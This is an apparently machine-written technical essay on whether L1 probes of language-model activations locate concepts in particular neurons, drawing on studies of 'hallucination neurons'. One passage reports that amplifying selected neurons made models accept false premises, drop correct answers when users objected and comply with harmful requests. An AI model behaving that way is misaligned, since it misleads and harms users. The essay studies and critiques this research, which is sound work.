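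This objection applies to the gene study's Jaccard similarity of 0.335, which counts a swap of IGFBP5.1 for IGFBP5 as a complete miss even though their correlation is 0.978. The swap hardly matters to a doctor who only wants a prognosis, just as it hardly matters which of two near-identical coordinates a misuse monitor reads. But such swaps matter a great deal for a claim that the concept is located in particular units. An engineer who switches off the selected coordinate to remove the concept may find that the near-duplicate the probe left out still carries the information.

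## Does it matter which coordinates the probe reads?

Rotating activations onto their principal components makes the coordinates uncorrelated, but it also changes which coordinates an L1 probe selects. The rotation loses no information, and a dense probe with an L2 penalty makes exactly the same predictions before and after it. An L1 probe's predictions can change because rotation alters the sum of the absolute weights, which is what the L1 penalty measures. The list of selected coordinates is therefore informative about the model only if the axes were meaningful to begin with.

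### One direction, two penalties

Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and represents a concept along one direction, a vector v of length 1. If v lies on an axis, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute entries) is 1. If v is spread evenly, every entry has size 1/64, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1, and the L1 norm is 4,096/64 = 64. For a random direction it is about 51. The sum of squares is always 1, so a probe with weights v has the same L2 penalty in all three cases, but its L1 penalty is 64 times larger when v is spread evenly than when v lies on an axis.

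Suppose half the texts are positive, their activations lie 4 units further along v than those of the negative texts, and each coordinate otherwise varies as independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The table gives the best accuracy a probe can reach with a given number of coordinates.

| Coordinates used | v on one axis | v spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 53.9% |
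| 100 | 97.7% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 83.8% |
| 4,096 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

In the spread case the list is also arbitrary. With all weights at zero, the gradient for each coordinate has size 1/64, or about 0.016, and with 1,000 texts its sampling error is about the same. Since all 4,096 coordinates are equally relevant, which ones enter first depends on noise. When v lies on an axis, the gradient for that coordinate is 1, about sixty times the sampling error. Trained on the same 1,000 texts, a dense probe whose weights are the difference between the class averages would reach about 92% in both cases.

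Noise in real activations is correlated and uneven, so single coordinates can do better or worse than this, but how well they do still depends on the axes.

### When an L1 penalty saves data

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, defines a learning algorithm as rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property because rotating the weights along with the inputs preserves both the predictions and the sum of squared weights, so the solution rotates too. Unpenalised logistic regression, most support vector machines, and neural networks trained in the usual way from suitably random starting weights are also rotationally invariant. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is not, so its predictions can depend on the choice of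 coordinates.

Ng proved that if a few of n features are enough for a good classifier, L1 logistic regression can do nearly as well with a number of training examples that grows only logarithmically with n. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, some problem with a single relevant feature requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n. Going from 768 to 4,096 coordinates multiplies the logarithm of n by 1.25 and n by 5.3. In Ng's simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 classifier's error stayed low as the number of features rose to 1,000, while the L2 classifier's error approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

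This saving disappears if the axes are arbitrary. Consider a procedure that rotates the activations at random and then fits an L1 probe. Rotating the inputs beforehand makes no difference on average, since a fixed rotation followed by a random one is still a random rotation. The procedure is therefore rotationally invariant, and Ng's lower bound applies to it. This means an L1 probe has no general advantage unless the concept lines up with a few axes. The bound concerns the worst case, so dense probes may still need little data in some cases.

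Randomly rotating the activations can also show whether the original axes matter for a concept. If an L1 probe needs no more coordinates after the rotation than before to reach the same accuracy, the original axes represent that concept no more sparsely than random axes do.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Neurons have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes their axes special. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it and back afterwards can change the result. For example, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Two concepts that share a neuron can also interfere when they pass through its nonlinearity, which is a reason to expect training to put some concepts on separate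 neurons.

The residual stream has no such step. Each block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with the same outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters and found only tiny changes in its loss. An L1 probe could select different coordinates in the original and the rotated copy, although the two behave alike on every text. Without a privileged basis, one would expect a concept to contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of d coordinates, which is the 1/64 in the example above. The 9,216 coordinates in the BERT study of machine-written text come from the residual stream, so the study has weaker grounds for claiming to have located a signal in particular units than it would if they were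 neurons in the strict sense.

The axes of real residual streams are not completely arbitrary. Earlier work had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 unusually large coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their own model. The activations' kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, was far above the Gaussian value of 3, but a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed just as well and had no outliers in the stream.

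By elimination, they suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately. Caples and Neuhaus tested this on a model with 12 million parameters in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm that treats all directions alike. Stochastic gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. So the outliers seem to be a by-product of training. They are only weak evidence that ordinary concepts line up with the stream's coordinates, since a few coordinates can be very large while most concepts are spread over all of them.

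### Standardising is a modelling choice

L1 selection also depends on the scale of each axis, since a coordinate with larger values needs less weight for the same effect. Standardising removes differences in spread, but it assumes that an effect of a given size per standard deviation should be penalised equally on every coordinate. Standardising even makes a dense probe depend on the axes, because it rescales the data along them.

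Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the Lasso to four datasets, once with standardised features and once with each feature divided by its largest absolute value. The two normalisations led different features to enter the model first. On a dataset about a class of chemical compounds, the five features with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other normalisation.

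They also worked out what happens to features that are either on or off. Suppose a feature is on in a share q of the texts, is uncorrelated with the others, and raises the target by β when it is on. Ignoring noise, the Lasso selects it under each scaling if:

- with no scaling, |β| q(1 − q) is larger than λ;
- with standardisation, |β| √(q(1 − q)) is larger than λ;
- with division by the variance, |β| is larger than λ.

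With β = 1 and λ = 0.2, standardisation keeps a feature that is on in half the texts (scaled effect 0.5) and drops one that is on in 1% of them (scaled effect 0.1), although both have the same effect when they are on. Dividing by the variance keeps both, but it makes the estimates noisier, so the probe is more likely to select a feature because of a coincidence in a few texts. No scaling is neutral, and the choice matters most for inputs that are rarely active, as SAE latents are by design.

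### Massive activations

Some coordinates are so large that standardising them causes problems of its own. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, and they stay roughly constant whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, the middle layers carry them, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign.

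*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, because of these outliers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. The paper is about evaluating SAEs, but the outliers are just as much of a problem for an L1 probe. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens but a value of 1,000 on 1% of tokens. Its overall standard deviation is about 100. Standardising shrinks the ordinary variation to 0.01, so using it incurs 100 times the usual penalty, and the probe will probably leave the coordinate out. Without standardisation, the probe can respond to the huge values with almost no penalty.

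Averaging over a passage can also turn such a coordinate into a measure of passage length. If its value is 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 20 for a passage of 50 tokens and about 10 for one of 100. If the positive texts tend to be shorter, an L1 probe may select the coordinate as a proxy for the concept.

Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. In Pythia-1.4B, the share also varied with depth, from 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 to 11% at the last layer. Anyone fitting an L1 probe to the residual stream should therefore check the largest coordinates at the chosen layer before deciding how to scale them.

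Researchers disagree about whether future models need these outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing how the model normalises its activations, without making it worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their output. The outliers reappeared in these models, which the paper presents as evidence that they serve a function.

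### Superposition

Although neurons form a privileged basis, a probe that reads them may still need many of them if the layer uses superposition. The layer then represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts' directions cannot all be orthogonal, and there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a construction that fits any number of concepts into two coordinates, as long as only one is present at a time. For five concepts, the vectors are spaced 72° apart on a circle of radius about 1.2. Each concept's readout is the dot product of its vector with the activation, minus 0.447, with negative results set to zero. The concept that is present gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours have a dot product of 0.447 and the other two have negative dot products, so all four give 0. The five concepts can therefore share two coordinates without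 error, but at most one of them lies on an axis, and each coordinate responds to several concepts.

Errors appear when concepts occur together. If the first and third are both present, the readout for the second is 0.447 instead of 0. Superposition should therefore suit concepts that rarely or never occur together. Two-word phrases are ideal because only one can end at any given token.

A concept can also be spread over several coordinates because the axes are rotated relative to the concepts, or because it combines simpler concepts that each have their own neuron. An L1 probe that selects many coordinates does not show which explanation applies.

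### What sparse probes found in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition and dedicated neurons in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of named people. For each layer they trained k-sparse probes, linear classifiers with at most k nonzero weights, and varied k from 1 to 256. They scored the probes on held-out data with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples found).

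L1 selection did about as well as the alternatives. Choosing the neurons with the largest L1 coefficients gave an average F1 of 0.818 for one neuron and 0.906 for eight, against 0.832 and 0.890 for the neurons with the largest difference in means. Eight random neurons reached 0.755. All of these neurons came from the 1,024 in each layer with the largest difference in means, so the random ones may have been better than average.

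In the early layers they found superposition. They probed for 21 compound terms such as "social security", using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. The choice of axes also mattered. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons in a layer predicted compound terms better than the 50 best coordinates after a random change of axes.

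Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one kind of context, such as French text, Go code or patent documents. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Other features could not be read well from just a few neurons. A probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons and reached 90% accuracy.

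The team warned that it is "extremely difficult" to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because the neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were rare among the randomly chosen negative examples. An L1 probe with a single nonzero coefficient and excellent accuracy could mislead an auditor in the same way.

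### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, approached the question through the model's behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a model's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are", and their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form to the wrong one. Call this preference m. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of other units with their averages over a dataset and computed two scores:

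faithfulness = ( m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact ) / ( m of the full model − m with nothing intact )

completeness = ( m with everything except the circuit intact − m with nothing intact ) / ( m of the full model − m with nothing intact )

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour.

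A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, and was as small as the smallest circuit built from SAE latents. This result depended on the search method. With integrated gradients, a common method for estimating each unit's effect on the output, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but a newer method closed the gap. Circuits built from the MLP's outputs, which are linear combinations of those neurons without a privileged basis, needed about 100 times as many units as neuron circuits. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also favoured neurons over outputs by a wide margin.

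For L1 probes, this is a good reason to prefer neurons to residual-stream coordinates as inputs. But a probe's coefficients may not pick out the circuit, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's choice of verb, while a probe's weights depend on how well the neurons predict a label. A neuron that affects the verb can get zero weight because another neuron carries the same information, and a neuron with a large weight may have no effect on the verb. The 200 neurons are also for only one simple grammatical choice in sentences built from templates, and the team says that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

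## What did re-examination of the "hallucination neurons" find?

Language models sometimes give false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 probe to look for neurons that predict hallucination, and reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough and that changing them changed the model's behaviour. Several groups have since repeated or extended the work, which makes it a good test of how far to trust the neurons an L1 probe selects. The later studies also found that a small set of neurons can be used to detect false answers, but that refitting the probe selects a partly different set. They disagree about whether the selected neurons affect the truth of an answer.

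### How Gao and colleagues found the neurons

They began with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, 1,000 of each. GPT-4o then marked the words in each answer that state the fact.

For each neuron they computed a contribution score. A neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation z, and the MLP's output h is the sum of these products over all neurons in the layer. The score at one token is the length of the neuron's own product divided by the length of the whole output:

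score = |z| · ‖w‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose z is 3, w has length 0.5 and h has length 50. The score is then 1.5/50, or 0.03. If h had length 25 on another text, the same activation would score 0.06, and the score of every other neuron whose activation stayed the same would also double. The shared denominator can therefore make scores within a layer correlate even when the activations do not.

Each answer provides two sets of neuron scores, one averaged over the factual words and one over the remaining words. Scores from the factual words of false answers are positive examples, and all other scores are negative examples. Gao and colleagues labelled the examples this way to exclude neurons that respond to any statement of fact, or to the wording around it. They fitted L1 logistic regression to the scores of all the model's neurons and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

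As a control, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both sets of classifiers on single answers, half true and half false, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives accuracy for four of their six models, with the random neurons' accuracy in brackets. The last column is for questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Biomedical (BioASQ) | Invented entities |
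|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The probes selected very few neurons, about 35 out of 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the results are impressive for so few neurons, particularly as the probes were trained only on TriviaQA. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the selected neurons did worse than both guessing and randomly chosen neurons. In Mistral-7B, randomly chosen neurons reached 80.9% on the same task, so information about invented entities seems to be widespread in that model.

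The control shows that the selected neurons beat an arbitrary list of the same length, but it can't establish what a localisation claim needs, which is that no other list would do as well. The documentation for the team's code, thunlp's *H-Neurons*, says that an L2 probe is typically 1–3% more accurate and recommends it to anyone who only wants a detector. The short list therefore loses little accuracy, but that would be true whether the signal were confined to a few neurons or carried by many different short lists.

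### Six unlike tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, fitted separate L1 probes for six domains in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The domains were general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code, and every probe was tested on all six. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on a probe's own domain and 0.563 on the others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap appeared in all five models. Probes transferred somewhat better between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions.

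Some probes did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is possible, because both tasks have only two possible answers. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task, most of its errors there are "yes" answers, and a probe can find them by detecting which answer the model is giving. On a task where most errors are "no" answers, the same probe would rank errors below correct answers. The code probe's AUROC on code itself was only 0.563, so it had learned little about errors in code.

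Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted each probe with five random seeds. The selected sets of neurons had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.467, which they took as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. This is far above chance, since two random lists of 100 neurons from the 322,560 in their smallest model would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0002. But for lists of equal length, 0.467 means that two refits share only about 64% of their neurons, so more than a third of the list changes. The result therefore supports the existence of a signal much more strongly than it supports the selection of any particular neuron.

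Whether the figure is worrying also depends on what the seeds changed, which Vaddi and Vaddi do not specify. If each seed produced a new split of the texts, some turnover in the list is normal. If the training texts stayed the same, a fully converged L1 fit should return almost the same list every time, and 0.467 would be a poor result.

### The five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, its medical counterpart. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which contains general questions from the web. Like Gao and colleagues, they kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. But they counted every neuron with a nonzero weight as an H-neuron, including those with negative weights, which are more active when the answer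 is true.

Their probes on Gemma selected nine neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open, with AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628. They describe this as exceeding the original results on the first two datasets, but this compares two different measures. Their gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. On TriviaQA their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false answers) was 71.2%, compared with the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues got from the same model with about four times as many neurons. The probes replicated the original detection result but did not clearly improve on it.

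Cavus and colleagues then propose five diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims that a behaviour is localised in a few neurons. The results in the table are for Gemma. Where there are three numbers, they are for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order. The TriviaQA diagnostics come from a second run, which selected ten neurons.

| Diagnostic | Measurement | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
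| Correlation | Share of selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Bootstrap stability | Mean Jaccard similarity between lists from at least five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| L1 against L2 | Share of the list found among the same number of largest L2 weights | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
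| Intervention | Effect of scaling the selected neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed number | Small effect |
| Overlap | Jaccard similarity between lists from different datasets or models | At or near zero | 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.08 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, 0 for BioASQ and NQ-Open |

The first three diagnostics gave warnings on every dataset. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were highly correlated with a neuron outside the list, and no neuron was on all three lists. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucination, but that the probe picked them from correlated clusters in which other neurons might have worked equally well, as the theory of L1 selection would predict.

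### How much do the warnings prove?

The thresholds are conventions, and Cavus and colleagues call them guidelines that need systematic study. Each diagnostic also has weaknesses of its own.

Sampling noise alone cannot explain why so many H-neurons have a highly correlated partner, even with 348,160 neurons to search. If all the neurons were independent, the largest chance correlation with a given neuron would be about 0.15 on 1,000 texts, and it would reach 0.7 only with about 30 texts. However, the neurons' scores are not independent, partly because they share a denominator. Nearly every neuron in the model may have a partner above 0.7, whether or not the probe selects it. Cavus and colleagues do not report the share for randomly chosen neurons. If that share is also around 86%, the diagnostic would give a warning about any list of neurons. The warning would still be fair for L1 selection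 on these scores, but it would not be evidence of anything specific to the H-neurons.

A correlation of 0.7 is also too weak to show that two neurons are interchangeable, since they share only 49% of their variance. If a selected neuron correlates at 0.4 with the label, a partner that correlates at 0.7 with that neuron could have any correlation with the label from −0.37 to 0.93. The partner might predict hallucination better than the selected neuron, or carry no information about it. A more direct test would be to replace each selected neuron with its partner, refit the probe and see whether accuracy falls.

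The bootstrap's five resamples give ten pairs of lists to compare, and the pairs are not independent. The threshold is also harder to meet for short lists. Replacing one neuron in a list of ten lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.82, but replacing one in a list of four lowers it to 0.6, which fails. The 0.69 for BioASQ is so close to the threshold that another five resamples could put it above. As with the refits by Vaddi and Vaddi, all three values are far above chance, which would be about 0.00001 for lists of ten. They mean that roughly 62% to 82% of the neurons in one list also appear in another. The BERT study of machine-written text got more stable selections, so this much turnover isn't inevitable.

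The comparison with L2 weights is strict. To count as a match on TriviaQA, a neuron must have one of the ten largest weights out of 348,160. A neuron with the fiftieth-largest weight counts as a miss, even though it is in the top 0.02%. A neuron from a large correlated cluster can also rank low because an L2 penalty splits the weight across the cluster. Reporting each selected neuron's rank would be more informative than reporting only whether it matched.

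The lack of a neuron common to all three datasets is also weak evidence. The NQ-Open list has only four neurons and comes from a probe that barely works. Two fits on resampled TriviaQA data have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.47, so two fits on different datasets are unlikely to have a higher one. By comparison, the similarity of 0.29 between the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists is fairly high. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on both of those lists and also on MedGemma's list for BioASQ, which makes it a better candidate for further study than the rest.

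The most direct evidence against unique localisation comes from testing the probes on each other's datasets. The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes have no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The BioASQ probe scored 0.969 there, so the two sets of neurons are not fully interchangeable, but probes can capture much of the same information without sharing any neurons.

### Why the studies disagree on transfer

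The probes fitted by Cavus and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.83 on the datasets they were fitted on and 0.73 across the six pairings of different datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi found a larger drop, from 0.78 to 0.56. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. Cavus and colleagues used TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which all require the model to give a short fact in its own words. Vaddi and Vaddi also used TriviaQA, but in their other five tasks the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, for instance whether a sentence about a company is positive, negative or neutral. A wrong choice there is a classification error, which may have little in common with making up a name.

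The task's format therefore changes along with its subject, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The re-examination also used a different score from the original. It multiplied the activation by the length of the output vector but did not divide by the length of the layer's total output, so a general rise or fall in activity between tasks could throw off a probe.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) suggests that probes can fail to transfer between datasets even when all of them are about medicine. The study tested four models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and two sets of questions about research abstracts from PubMed. Probes trained on either PubMed set were near chance on the exam questions, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.59. Between the two PubMed sets, AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.90 in three models but only about 0.57 in the fourth.

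The signal can be narrower still. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked models for academic references and trained separate dense probes to detect false authors, titles, venues, years and identifiers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, although all the fields came from the same references. One short list of neurons may therefore not cover everything called "hallucination".

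A probe that transfers to other datasets may still not be a usable detector. The BioASQ probe had AUROCs of 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two datasets, but its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. It ranked false answers somewhat above true ones, but the cut-off learned on BioASQ did not suit the other datasets. Using the probe on new questions would require some labelled answers to reset the cut-off.

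### How few neurons does detection need?

The claim that under 0.1% of neurons predict hallucination partly reflects the probe's settings, not only how concentrated the signal is. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty by searching for the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Including the model's accuracy favours lists of neurons that can be suppressed with little damage, which tends to keep the lists short.

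Part of the sparsity may also come from the scale of the inputs. If the 10,240 neurons in a layer made equal contributions in unrelated directions, each would have a score of 1/√10,240, or about 0.01. An L1 penalty heavily penalises the use of inputs this small unless researchers standardise them, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues mention doing so.

Vankadaru and colleagues got a very different result when they used L1 logistic regression. They used about 21,000 examples per model and the neurons of a single layer. Their L1 probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, but did not clearly outperform 500 neurons picked at random from the same layer. In BioMistral-7B, for example, the L1 probe with 3,806 neurons had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.807 for the random neurons.

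They also compared random neurons with the neurons that, taken one at a time, best separated true from false answers. The selected neurons were clearly better only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 the two performed alike. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) found the same pattern on general-knowledge questions with another way of ranking neurons. Random neurons from the same layers were competitive in larger sets, while selection helped in very small ones. This fits the original control, at least for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, because Gao and colleagues compared selected and random neurons there in small lists, of about 35 and nine respectively.

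Random neurons may do so well because a single pattern of activity dominates the layer. Vankadaru and colleagues found that the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 48% to 77% of the variance. This component alone predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for their best probes. If most neurons take part in this pattern, each is a noisy measurement of it, and combining a few hundred gives a good estimate of it.

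In the same study, which neurons ranked highest depended on how the researchers measured activity. Using the contribution score instead of the output of the nonlinearity changed the AUROC by less than 0.003 in almost every case. But the top-50 lists from the two measures shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model. These lists come from ranking neurons one at a time, so the instability is not unique to the L1 penalty.

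### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 (which switches them off) to 3 and measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. The team concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

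None of these four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues describe a random-neuron control for detection but not for these interventions, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to the H-neurons. Tripling a neuron's activation can push a model outside its normal range, as they acknowledge, and tripling the activations of neurons other than the H-neurons might have the same effect.

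Vaddi and Vaddi measured errors directly while scaling the H-neurons' activations in three models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points. Neither this change nor the effect of tripling their activations was statistically significant. Since most of the tasks have a fixed set of answers, this doesn't rule out an effect on answers that a model composes freely.

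Cavus and colleagues report that switching off the selected neurons had a larger effect than switching off random ones, but their evidence is weak. Switching off the nine TriviaQA neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points may have nothing to do with which neurons they chose. The remaining percentage point is five answers in 500. They tested significance against the unmodified model, not against switching off random neurons. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, while switching off random neurons raised it by 1.8.

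The direction of the effect is also odd, because accuracy fell when the neurons were switched off, whereas false answers should have become rarer if the neurons caused hallucination. One possible reason is that the lists included neurons with negative weights, which are more active in true answers. Another is that the scoring counted refusals as incorrect, so a more cautious model would have looked less accurate. The suppression may also have damaged the model in general, a possibility Cavus and colleagues did not test.

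In the medical models, Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the selected neurons had a slightly larger effect than steering random ones (0.012 against 0.008), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some test sets contained fewer than 50 false answers, too few to detect a modest effect.

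The clearest positive result is for citations. Chen and colleagues considered direct selection unstable because the contribution scores are highly correlated, so they combined an elastic net with stability selection (repeated fits on subsamples). In Qwen2.5-32B, suppressing the selected neurons made references more accurate, amplifying them made references less accurate, and suppressing random neurons brought no improvement. They selected neurons separately for each field of a reference, so their targets were much narrower than hallucination in general. It is not clear whether the steadier selection method, the narrower target or the larger model explains why they succeeded where others did not.

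## Does the model use the selected units, or do they only correlate with the concept?

A probe can give a coordinate a large weight only because that coordinate cancels noise in another. A coordinate can also track a concept closely even though nothing later in the model depends on it. To find out whether a model uses a coordinate, researchers have to change the coordinate's value while the model is running. The BERT study of machine-written text changed the probe's input instead, so its results show what the probe uses.

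### How a coordinate can earn its weight by cancelling noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain recordings, and the same mathematics applies to activations. Suppose a signal s is +1 on texts that show the concept and −1 on texts that don't. An unrelated property of the text, such as its topic, adds Gaussian noise d with variance 4. The activation's first coordinate is s + d and its second is d. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

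The second coordinate gets as large a weight as the first, even though it, unlike a proxy, has no correlation with the concept. It still improves the prediction, and statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. On its own, it classifies 50% of texts correctly, the same as guessing. The first coordinate alone gets 69% right and the two together get 100%, so removing the suppressor would make the probe much less accurate.

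Only a strong L1 penalty keeps the suppressor out. With both coordinates standardised and half the mean squared error as the loss, the first coordinate enters at λ = 0.45 as λ decreases, and the suppressor enters at λ = 0.21. At λ = 0.1 their weights are 1.29 and −1.05. A suppressor never enters first, because its average is the same on positive and negative texts, but it can soon have one of the largest weights on the list as λ decreases further.

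The minus sign doesn't reliably identify the coordinate without signal either. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the coordinate without signal gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. Two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the two coordinates carries the signal.

Checking that a probe's weights are reproducible does not filter out suppressors. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which one group of channels contained a distracting signal but not the signal of interest. Logistic regression gave that group large weights with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, and these weights were highly stable across datasets.

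### Converting weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues call a probe's weights a filter, because they extract the signal and block the noise. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. For a probe with weights w and an activation covariance matrix Σ, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Each entry in the converted pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's weighted sum, divided by the variance of that sum. In the example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4. The first entry is therefore 5 − 4 = 1 and the second is 4 − 4 = 0, so the pattern correctly places the signal in the first coordinate only. In the simulation with 64 channels, the L1 weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.65, while the converted patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99.

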